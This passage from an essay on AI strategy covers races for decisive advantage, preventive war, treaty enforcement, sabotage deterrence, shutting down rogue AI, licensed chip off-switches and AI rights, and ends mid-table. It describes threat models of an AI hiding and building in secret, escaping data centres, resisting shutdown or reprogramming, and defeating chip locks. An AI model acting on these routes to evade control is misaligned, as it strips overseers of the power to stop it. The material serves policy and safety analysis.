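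Even a much larger arsenal might not be decisive against a state with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and stopped a nuclear state from credibly threatening to retaliate. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or interfere before the leader finished.

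### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain such an advantage just by growing, without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility, leaving aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Its conclusions are tentative, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

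In Binder's basic calculation technology stands still, so growth is steady and a lead stays in proportion. But if a larger economy also improves its technology faster, its growth rate rises with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The table applies it to two countries that do not trade or share technology, with k = 0.05. The larger country starts by growing at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent.

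| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

The formula reaches infinity in year 10, so it must fail before then. It also ignores trade. Countries that trade grow as one bloc, and if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, tried to grow without trading, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might reach a majority alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, but it would rise to about 73 percent if the American economy became eight times larger relative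 to the rest of the world's.

No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in several countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its former level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could use that fact to negotiate favourable terms or reduce its trade gradually.

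The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that others would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, for example by having AI systems direct German workers in German factories. Much of the new machinery, including robots that build robots, would then be in Germany. To stop the technology from spreading, the American government would have to block profitable sales, keep out spies and stop foreigners from taking exported machines apart. Forethought thinks this would take a very large, coordinated effort, which might come from a group that had seized power in a coup or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

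A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed entirely by programs. This is plausible for research secrets, but less so for machines that a country exports. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start, certainly with years and perhaps with months, assuming nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo.

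Members of a winning alliance would have reason to worry that some of their partners would outgrow them next. If 51 of 100 equal parties could ally and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and that if the winner were a single country, its government could stop regions from breaking away.

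Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Almost all the sun's energy misses the Earth, so a country that claimed that energy while ahead would stay ahead even after others caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources.

Forethought also considers a single company that alone has the best AI. If the company bought $1 trillion of equipment and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that Forethought estimates for the rest of the world. With yearly doubling, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought first thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI, but later judged it more plausible for a company whose software had already improved explosively. The company would also need its government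 to stand by while it acquired most of the world's industry.

### When a lead widens by itself

A lead in AI quality can grow even if rivals copy well. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower whose AI systems differ in quality and in how widely each economy uses them. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. A simplified version with plenty of hardware shows how these effects combine. Let q be the leader's lead in quality and d its lead in use, and write their rates of change as

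q̇ = −aq + bd and ḋ = cq − ed.

Here a and e measure how quickly copying erodes each lead, and b and c how strongly each lead feeds the other. Both leads eventually widen if

b × c > a × e.

Suppose each lead would shrink at 20 percent a year on its own. If b and c are both 0.1, the two leads together still shrink, at about 10 percent a year. If both are 0.3, the leads grow at about 10 percent a year, even though neither would grow on its own.

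Sytsma ran simulations over a wide range of assumptions because nobody knows the real values. Some led to convergence, while others turned modest leads into extreme dominance, sometimes without explosive self-improvement. The follower could do much more to change the outcome while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that AI systems can completely replace human workers and that their owners can rely on them. The results therefore apply to a leader that has already solved the control problem. A leader that had not might lose its advantage to its own systems.

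### Restraint under competition

A country could in principle decline to automate its economy, or consume most of what its robots produced. Binder doubts that many would do so for long. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology.

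At Binder's growth rates, a country that holds back could fall far behind one that does not. Suppose two countries start equal, one reinvests everything and doubles its output every year, and the other reinvests half and doubles its output every 20 months. After ten years the first has grown about 1,000-fold and the second 64-fold. The first can then outproduce the second by about sixteen to one, even though the second is far richer than when it started.

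This argument is weakest in the early years, when only a few firms can supply advanced chips and the machines that make them, because an agreement among those firms' governments could cover nearly everyone. The argument becomes stronger as more countries gain complete supply chains. A country that trusted its nuclear deterrent might also accept being outproduced, as small nuclear states already accept having larger economies as neighbors.

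### Attacking before it is too late

A country that sees a rival outgrowing it may decide to fight while it can still win. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that such wars are puzzling because war destroys things both sides value, so there is some division of the spoils that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that neither can guarantee that it will keep its promises later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power can create it.

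Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth a year for two years. A war costs each side 20 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning this year but only 20 percent next year. If it attacks now, it can expect

0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140.

If the declining state waits, fighting next year will be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so the rising state will not have to offer it anything then. Even if the rising state hands over all 100 units this year, that is less than the 140 the declining state expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

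Both states would have done better with a deal that gave the declining state 150 units of wealth and the rising state 50, because war gives them 140 and 20 on average. But the rising state would have to hand over 50 units next year, when it could safely refuse. Its leaders may sincerely promise to pay, but they or their successors could change their minds. Peace would be possible if the declining state's chance of winning next year were at least 60 percent, because it could then use the threat of war to get at least 40 units.

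The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the wealth continues indefinitely at 100 units a year, each year's delay reduces the value of anything by 10 percent, and war costs each side 200 units. All the wealth together is then worth 1,000, and attacking now is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 200 = 600. If the declining state waits, it can count on at most this year's 100 plus 90 percent of the value of fighting next year.

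| Time for its chance of winning to fall steadily from 80% to 20% | Chance next year | Most it can count on by waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 100 | It attacks |
| 6 years | 70% | 550 | It attacks |
| 15 years | 76% | 604 | Peace is possible |

The total loss of power is the same in every row. When the loss is slow, the rising state can compensate its rival a little each year, and the rival stays strong enough to insist on the next year's compensation.

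Self-replicating production could push countries towards the upper rows of the table. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry, and the rising state starts with a fifth, its rival starts with an 80 percent chance. If the rising state's industry grows by 7 percent a year and the rival's by 2 percent, the rival's chance falls by less than one percentage point in the first year, and peace is possible. If the rising state's industry doubles every year and the rival's doubles every two years, the rival's chance falls to 74 percent in the first year. Waiting is then worth about 585, so the rival attacks.

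Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more destructive. If each side lost 1,000 units in a war, the declining state would be worse off attacking even with an 80 percent chance of victory. But Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might attack if it thought it could keep the war limited, for example by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip plants. It would have to attack before its rival finished the superintelligence. They think a racing state can avoid this risk only if its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they could win the race themselves.

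Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. In that period, a government with poor information might attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was about to become unstoppable. A rival that was not close to that point would therefore want inspectors who could confirm it.

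### The first-mover dilemma

A preventive attack is possible only if somebody sees the shift in power coming. In Herd's 2024 scenario nobody does, because the owner of an AGI tells it to hide and build. Whoever does this first probably wins, so each owner has to guess what the others are doing, and the least scrupulous owner decides when the contest begins.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they expect others to. That differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat even if it knew the other would not. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to an owner, building alone 2, building while others build 1, and being caught unprepared 0. If p is the probability that everyone else holds back, restraint is the better choice when

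3p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be more than one half. An owner who is 90 percent sure of a single rival will therefore hold back. With nine rivals, each 90 percent trustworthy, the chance that all of them hold back is only 39 percent, and the same owner builds. Herd's fear of AGI spreading to more and more owners makes sense on these numbers, even if every owner would prefer peace. An owner who would rather win than share makes matters worse, since others may start building just because they suspect that such a person exists.

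John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Herd that if the first owner to act could defeat everyone else, it could use the same advantage to stop others from building dangerous systems. If that owner were reasonably responsible, the later stage with many owners would never arrive.

Herd accepts much of this in preferring that a single power or a small coalition stop AGI from spreading. But responsible owners might not act. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. A surprise attack may also succeed by means a lawful government would refuse to use. And if a government did set out to disable foreign AI projects, its rivals would foresee a permanent loss of power, which makes attacking early attractive. Wentworth's objection therefore shows that prevention may be possible, but not that the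 first owner would choose it or that others would let it happen peacefully.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

In an exchange with Herd, a LessWrong user called Noosphere89 argued that both sides could grow exponentially and that the lawful majority would start far ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a more general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people could copy any strategy that an AI system with hostile goals and the same resources could use to gain influence, with the help of AI systems they control. If people start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

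Christiano does not claim that this is always true. People need air, food and a stable climate, for instance, and an AI system could threaten all of these without harming itself. Herd doubts that the lawful side would use its advantage fully. Suppose a secret project has 1 percent of the world's industry and doubles yearly, while the lawful side reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. The project would draw level in about 17 years, by the overtaking formula given earlier. That is a long time to remain hidden, so the lawful side can restrain its growth moderately and still be reasonably safe from being outgrown. If it hardly grew, the project would catch up in only about seven years.

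The project might not need to catch up, though, if weapons favour the attacker. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that powerful, well-behaved AGIs could protect people from bad ones in many situations. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity and international coordination would probably not solve these problems.

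Defenders also have to protect many places at once. If the lawful side spreads 99 units of strength evenly over 1,000 cities, power stations and data centres, each has about 0.1 units. An attacker with a single unit would be ten times stronger at any site it attacked. But attacking reveals the attacker, which then has to survive retaliation from 99 units. A hidden project would therefore need to disable most of its opponents at once, stay hidden after attacking, or be willing to lose everything.

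In computer security, greater spending by both sides may favour the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that defence can improve relative to attack as both invest more. If a program has 100 equally obscure flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is only 1 percent. If the defender finds 90, that chance is 90 percent, and if it finds them all, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Cheap AI labour could let defenders search this thoroughly. They could not repair the human body against a new disease in the same way, so a lawful majority might be safe from hackers and still vulnerable to biological attack.

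### One AI power or many

These considerations affect how many strong AI systems are likely to survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the second of whom also proposed rights for AGIs, call this the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first power-seeking AGI attacks as soon as it can, and a second tries to defend itself. The first wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AGI is behind. The time each takes to become capable does not matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both and it cancels out.

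In one example, with time measured in days, the average lag is 60, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and the first AGI is almost certain to win. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. The first AGI's chance of winning is then only about 0.3 percent, allowing for some uncertainty in each figure. Defence is equally fast in both examples, but it is little help to a system that starts too late.

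Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose whether to attack. A system that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since it could lose everything if a more advanced rival struck while it was preparing an attack. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive, because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, its chance of defeating all ten is about 35 percent. But rivals that run the same software may share a flaw, and one method could then defeat them all.

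Coalitions can also restrain a leader that is stronger than any single rival. Suppose one AI power has 30 percent of all industry and seven others have 10 percent each. The leader could beat any one of them, but probably not all seven. If it doubles every year while they double every two years, it will match their combined industry in about 2.4 years, which leaves them time to notice the danger and form an alliance. If it doubles every month while they double every two months, they have only about 2.4 months to do so. Like the declining state in the two-year example, they would have to act while they were still stronger.

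To gain a decisive advantage, the leader must also have a lead over its rivals that is long compared with the time each round of improvement takes. If it takes three months to train a better model, a leader six months ahead gets only two rounds before its rivals reach the point where it started. Close competition therefore makes a decisive advantage less likely, although it can tempt developers to release systems they cannot control.

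Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many AI powers than with one. If each new AGI had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would have only a 10 percent chance of being friendly. Among a large number of AGIs, about a tenth would be friendly, and people could also form alliances with some of the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people might die in wars among AI systems even if no system wanted to harm them. The argument also depends on the friendly share not shrinking. If unfriendly systems reinvested everything while friendly ones spent half their output on human needs, the friendly share could fall from 10 percent to below 1 percent within nine years at Binder's growth rates.

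## Stopping an attempt once it has been found

A coalition that is still stronger than a secret project has to act before the project outgrows it. After an alarm, the coalition must confirm that the threat is real, identify who is responsible, decide on a response and carry it out, all while the project keeps growing. It must then check that no copy or second site survives.

### From the alarm to the first action

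Confirming an attempt is slow because a suspect can refuse entry or ask for time to explain. To limit the delay, MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the treaty's Executive Council then calls an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could enter on the sixth day if the council decided at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model, allows up to ten days for the answer alone.

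But the council can call an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Unless the accused country had to abstain, either one could block an inspection of its own territory.

Inspectors who find an undeclared factory may still not know whether a government, a company or an AI system ordered it. This matters because a government that learns of a rogue factory in its territory can send its own police, while one that ordered the factory will stall. Tracing a network attack can also take days. OpenAI took four to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, even though it could search its own records.

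The decision can take far longer than either of these steps. American aircraft bombed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in June 2025, almost sixteen years after Western governments had revealed it. Governments first tried sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm, which reportedly destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and a 2015 agreement that limited the programme. They had reasons to do so, but a project that doubled every year would have grown more than 50,000-fold in that time.

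Rehearsals might make decisions faster. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Governments could also make some decisions in advance. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit breakers", like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. He recommends them mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Against a system that resists, he prefers steps that officials authorise one by one and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Requiring authorisation makes a response to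 a false alarm less likely, but it brings back the delay that automatic action avoids.

If confirmation takes six days, tracing four, and deciding and acting another four, the total is two weeks. The table compares this optimistic case with slower ones.

| Time from alarm to action | Growth if the project doubles yearly | If it doubles monthly | If it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3% | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
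| 2 months | 12% | 4-fold | About 400-fold |
| 6 months | 41% | 64-fold | About 70 million-fold |

A real project would run short of materials long before it grew 70 million-fold. Still, governments could use ordinary diplomacy to deal with a project that doubled every year, but if it doubled every week, they would have time only for measures they had prepared and authorised beforehand.

### Measures that rely on the project's dependence

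*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names three conditions for an off switch to work. People have to recognise the danger in time, be able to reach the parts involved, and be able to stop them without causing something worse. It also distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. For example, switching off the AI system that designed a secret factory would not stop the contractors already building it.

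Sanctions cut off goods and money, so they take effect only when the project's stores run out. A factory with six months of spare parts can keep running for that long under an embargo. Governments may also endure sanctions, as North Korea did when it kept building nuclear weapons after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Seizing equipment is faster if the local government cooperates, since police can empty a warehouse of chips in a day.

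Cutting power or network connections can stop a data centre within minutes, but may also cut off neighbours on the same lines. Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next class includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. The most drastic would shut down power and production over wide areas, probably disrupting medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would use these only against a threat worse than the catastrophe that the shutdown itself would almost certainly cause.

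Rival states could also agree on off-switches before any dispute. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. They also suggest chips that work only while several governments keep renewing a licence. Nobody would need to find these chips to stop them. If a project had hidden 10,000 of them with one-month licences, they would all stop within a month of the governments refusing to renew. Older chips that need no licence would keep running, as would any that a hidden industry made for itself.

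All these measures depend on the project getting something from others, whether parts, electricity, a connection or a licence. The more the project can make for itself, the less they achieve. Against a project with its own mines, reactor and chip plant, enforcers would be left with sabotage and military force.

### An AI system that has already spread

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another MIRI paper, describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if dangerous AI systems are confined to data centres. Once they have escaped, the machines they run on could be very difficult or impossible to find.

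Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme responses to a system that had spread around the world: setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area; shutting down the whole internet; and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system. Vermeer found none of the three reliable and warned of catastrophic collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). Because this finding concerns a system that has already spread, it does not mean that enforcers would be helpless against a project they had found at a single site.

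Gruetzemacher doubts that hunter programs could act fast enough to contain an emergency, but thinks they might later help enforcers remove whatever survived. He also warns that a hunter might need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, which would give enforcers a second powerful system to control.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should threaten sabotage early enough to discourage a bid for dominance. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to turn a lead in AI into dominance, its rivals would disable the project. Because each state expects this, it has little reason to try.

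The response would escalate in steps, from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then to physical attacks on the same targets. Further steps would be attacks on many data centres at once and threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want large data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and enough openness for attackers to identify and spare sites that only serve customers. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other.

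One objection is that a threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that red lines must be clear and that rivals must be able to monitor them. A red line on large training runs could meet both conditions, but automated research is much harder to define. Outsiders know what share of Anthropic's research Claude leads only because Anthropic published the figure. A rival that drew the line at 50 percent would have trouble telling when Anthropic had crossed it.

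Saboteurs also need to know where the project is. Burying a data centre protects it from bombs, but attackers may still be able to shut it down by disabling its power plant. Spreading the project across many sites is a better defence. If a project has ten sites and its opponents have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they have a 60 percent chance of finding all ten.

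The threat could also start the war it is meant to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and questions whether leaders would order it; if they wouldn't, the threat is empty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if rivals share some beliefs, above all that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. Any such arrangement would probably be temporary, it argues, because better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous projects easier. But it also argues that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, so that risk alone doesn't favour racing over MAIM.

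Katzke and Futerman think a treaty might need little enforcement of this kind. If political leaders understood that racing to superintelligence endangers everyone, the prospect of conflict could be enough to deter them. This argument follows from their view of the race as a trust dilemma, and it assumes that states act rationally. It applies less well to an owner who expects to win, or to an AI system that does not fear war.

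### Who may order an attack

MIRI's draft treaty explicitly allows the use of force. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may also take such action on its own. It must use force only as a last resort, publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action.

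The draft therefore requires consensus for an inspection but not for an air strike. This saves time in an emergency, but a country whose inspection request fails may have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a site it has never seen from inside. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, so it doesn't protect an attacker from retaliation by countries outside the treaty.

Scher and colleagues also try to give enforcers more time. A state that wants to leave the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. In their draft, they keep the chips because they are useful, and accept a shorter warning. Self-replicating production could make the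 rebuilding take less than a decade, since the estimate is based on factories built in the ordinary way.

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence is meant to remove the great powers' veto. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips at a few remote sites and could withdraw access from states that broke the rules. Separately, a minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could trigger remote off-switches. In an extreme case, any state with the means could still attack a site, including one run by the organisation.

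The number of votes required to act matters a great deal. If each of ten members had an independent 50 percent chance of voting to act against a real violation, all ten would do so only about once in a thousand cases, but at least three would do so about 95 percent of the time. A low threshold makes mistakes more likely, though requiring three votes is much safer than requiring one. If each member independently had a 10 percent chance of voting for a shutdown without good reason, at least one would do so 65 percent of the time, and at least three only 7 percent of the time. Real governments would not vote independently, since allies tend to vote together.

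This arrangement would work best while nearly all advanced chips came from factories that installed the switches. If a hidden industry made its own chips without switches, a vote could not shut them down, and enforcement would again depend on states willing to attack.

### Regrowth after an incomplete strike

An attack that destroys most of an ordinary industry can set it back by years. A company that buys 1,000 chips a month has 100,000 after 100 months. If it loses 99 percent of them, it needs another 99 months to replace them. A self-replicating stock recovers much faster. If a fraction s survives and the stock doubles in every period T, it regains its former size after

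R = T × log₂(1/s).

A project cut to 1 percent of its size needs about 6.6 doublings to recover. That takes between six and seven years if it doubles yearly, between six and seven months if it doubles monthly, and 46 days if it doubles weekly. Destroying 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent adds only 3.3 doublings. Enforcers therefore gain much more from finding the last surviving machines that could rebuild the project than from doing more damage at the main site.

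The formula assumes that the survivors can still make everything they need, which enforcers may be able to prevent. Feynman's Autofacs, for example, need a kilogram of imported parts for each new copy. Destroying the store of parts would stop growth until the next delivery, even if every machine survived. If a raid instead destroyed 990 out of 1,000 machines but missed a one-tonne store, the remaining ten would have enough parts to replace the rest. For a project with incomplete closure, the best target may therefore be something small, such as its parts store. A project with full closure would need no imports, but if it had only one chip plant and enforcers destroyed it, the project would have to rebuild the plant before it could grow again.

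If enforcers cannot destroy a project completely, they could keep attacking it. To keep a project that doubles yearly from growing, they would have to destroy about 6 percent of it every month. If it doubles weekly, they would have to destroy about 95 percent every month. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. The owner would learn from every attack, and might scatter the project more widely or bury it deeper.

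Enforcers also have to decide when to strike. Attacking the first site as soon as they find it may warn the rest of the project, but the whole project grows while they search for the other sites. A project that doubles yearly would grow by only 6 percent in a month, so waiting that long to find more sites is worthwhile. One that doubles weekly would become about 20 times as large in the same time.

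A quiet period after the attack does not prove that it succeeded. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a system from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. If authorities restore networks and power while a dormant copy survives, they may face the same threat again. Replacing the affected computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence that the system was gone, but would be enormously expensive. A seed of machinery in storage would be just as hard to rule out, because it draws no power and gives off no heat until somebody starts it. Enforcers would have to keep watching for as long as a seed could remain usable, though they would have another chance to detect it if it began to grow.

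Distance makes all of this slower in space. A warning sent from 30 astronomical units away, roughly the distance of Neptune, could reach the Earth in about four hours, but the Voyager 2 probe took twelve years to travel that far. A project that doubled every year would grow about 4,000-fold during such a journey, so the attackers would have to be strong enough to stop a project far larger than the one telescopes had seen when they set out. Faster spacecraft would help, as would armed machines stationed nearby in advance, though inspectors would need years to reach those machines and check what they were doing.

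## Arrangements that do not depend on catching every attempt

Enforcers who have to watch for dormant seeds and distant factories can never quite stop. Four kinds of proposal would reduce this work by removing a premise of Herd's argument, but each still requires some detection.

| Proposal | Premise it removes | What somebody must still detect |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that cannot replicate alone | A hidden system can grow wherever it finds energy and matter | Machines built without the restriction |
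| Making expansion unattractive | Somebody will keep trying | Actors who want more than the law offers them |
| One enforcer stronger than all others | A member can outgrow the rest | Small but very destructive weapons, and faults in the enforcer |
| Not building self-replicating production, or delaying it | The technology exists | Secret development, and ordinary automation that leads to the same result |

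### Machines that cannot replicate alone

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop on rules for machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The resulting guidelines are mainly a defence against the "autonomous replicator". *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines this as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to make another like itself. A machine that lacks either one cannot multiply without help.

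In the broadcast architecture, a machine gets all its instructions from outside in encrypted form. In the vitamin architecture, it needs a fuel or material that does not exist in nature. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme that uses both, in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms. Starting from one arm, twenty doublings would produce about a million. But the arms need parts, power and control signals from outside, so growth ends when anyone cuts off one of these supplies.

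The guidelines also recommend expiry dates, records of every copy, and encrypted blueprints. Encryption is meant to keep the machines from evolving. An error in an ordinary blueprint might change one detail, and a few such changes could help a machine survive outside its factory. If the blueprint is suitably encrypted, an error scrambles all of it, so the faulty copy can't build anything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls for laws against any replicator that could evolve or use living things as raw material.

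Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, the engineer who made molecular manufacturing widely known, argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004) that industry does not need self-replicating machines. Specialised tools in a factory can make parts, and other tools can join the parts into larger products, including tools for another factory. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, describes such systems as simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones. If he is right, manufacturers lose little by choosing the safer design. Jacobstein says one of these machines would stop working outside its factory, like a light bulb taken out of its socket.

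The broadcast architecture works well against a runaway machine, but less well against an AI system that runs the whole factory, because that system can send the instructions itself. If the factory's tools can together make a complete second factory, the factory is self-replicating even though no single tool is. The architecture therefore restrains an AI system only if somebody else controls the broadcast. Physical vitamins have the same weakness as Feynman's starter packs, because a project can stockpile them before it goes into hiding.

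### Chips that stop without fresh permission

Permission to operate is harder to hoard than parts if each grant works only once. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, suggested applying this to AI chips. Each chip would contain a counter that advances as the chip runs and that nobody can reset. A certificate would let one particular chip run through one particular range of the counter, after which the chip would need a new certificate.

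Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a similar design in more detail. He proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across every chip, each controlling a simple function that the chip needs to work.

1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authority.
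3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

An old licence cannot be reused because the random number is different every time. Taking the chip apart would not help a forger, because the block contains only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. The chip stops by default, so the design works even in a shielded bunker with no internet connection.

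Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable all 10,000. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the attacker has to succeed only once. If an attacker could disable each block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time, they would disable all of them on only about one chip in 22,000.

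That figure assumes the blocks fail independently. A flaw in the signature method could defeat all of them at once, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. He aims mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion. He treats a hostile state as a harder case, partly because a state may be involved in making the chips.

The authority's keys are the other target. Someone who copied them could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. He leaves open who those parties should be, although whoever holds the keys could shut down a rival's data centres.

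Chips already in use have no such blocks. By one rough estimate, based on conversations with chip companies, changing the chip itself takes more than two years, while changing its built-in software takes only a month or two. Petrie had earlier proposed a software version as the quickest option, but a skilled attacker might defeat it at a single point. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that more ambitious built-in guarantees are not ready for use and that work on them has stalled because they cost a lot and earn little. Nesov's plan would phase out unrestricted chips over a few years, during which some would remain in use.

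The same locks could restrain physical expansion. If a hidden factory's robots ran on licensed chips, they would stop when their licences ran out, however much ore and energy the factory had. Inspectors could also withhold a robot's licence and check that it stopped. If it kept going, that would be evidence of a violation even if the robot had not yet built anything. Without a licensing rule, inspectors would have to judge what the owner meant to do with an ordinary machine.

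But a project with its own chip plant could leave out the locks. Jacobstein warns that a ban that is 99.99 percent effective could still fail because of the remaining 0.01 percent. An illegal ten-thousandth of most goods would stay small, but unrestricted replicators that started as a ten-thousandth of all machines would match the rest after just over thirteen doublings if the rest did not grow. Jacobstein concludes that a determined adversary can get around most built-in controls, and that defenders may need active monitoring and something like an immune system. With locks in place, enforcers would still have to find the unrestricted machines, but they would no longer have to worry that any lawful factory could become unrestricted.

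### Rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that present law gives humans and AGIs motives for war even if both would prefer peace. Under that law, an AGI would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, and a replacement's goals would overlap by 80 percent, the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AGI would want to prevent that, which would make it more threatening and give people a stronger reason to act first.

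Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each entry below is what one side gets. The numbers are invented, but their order matches the problem.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
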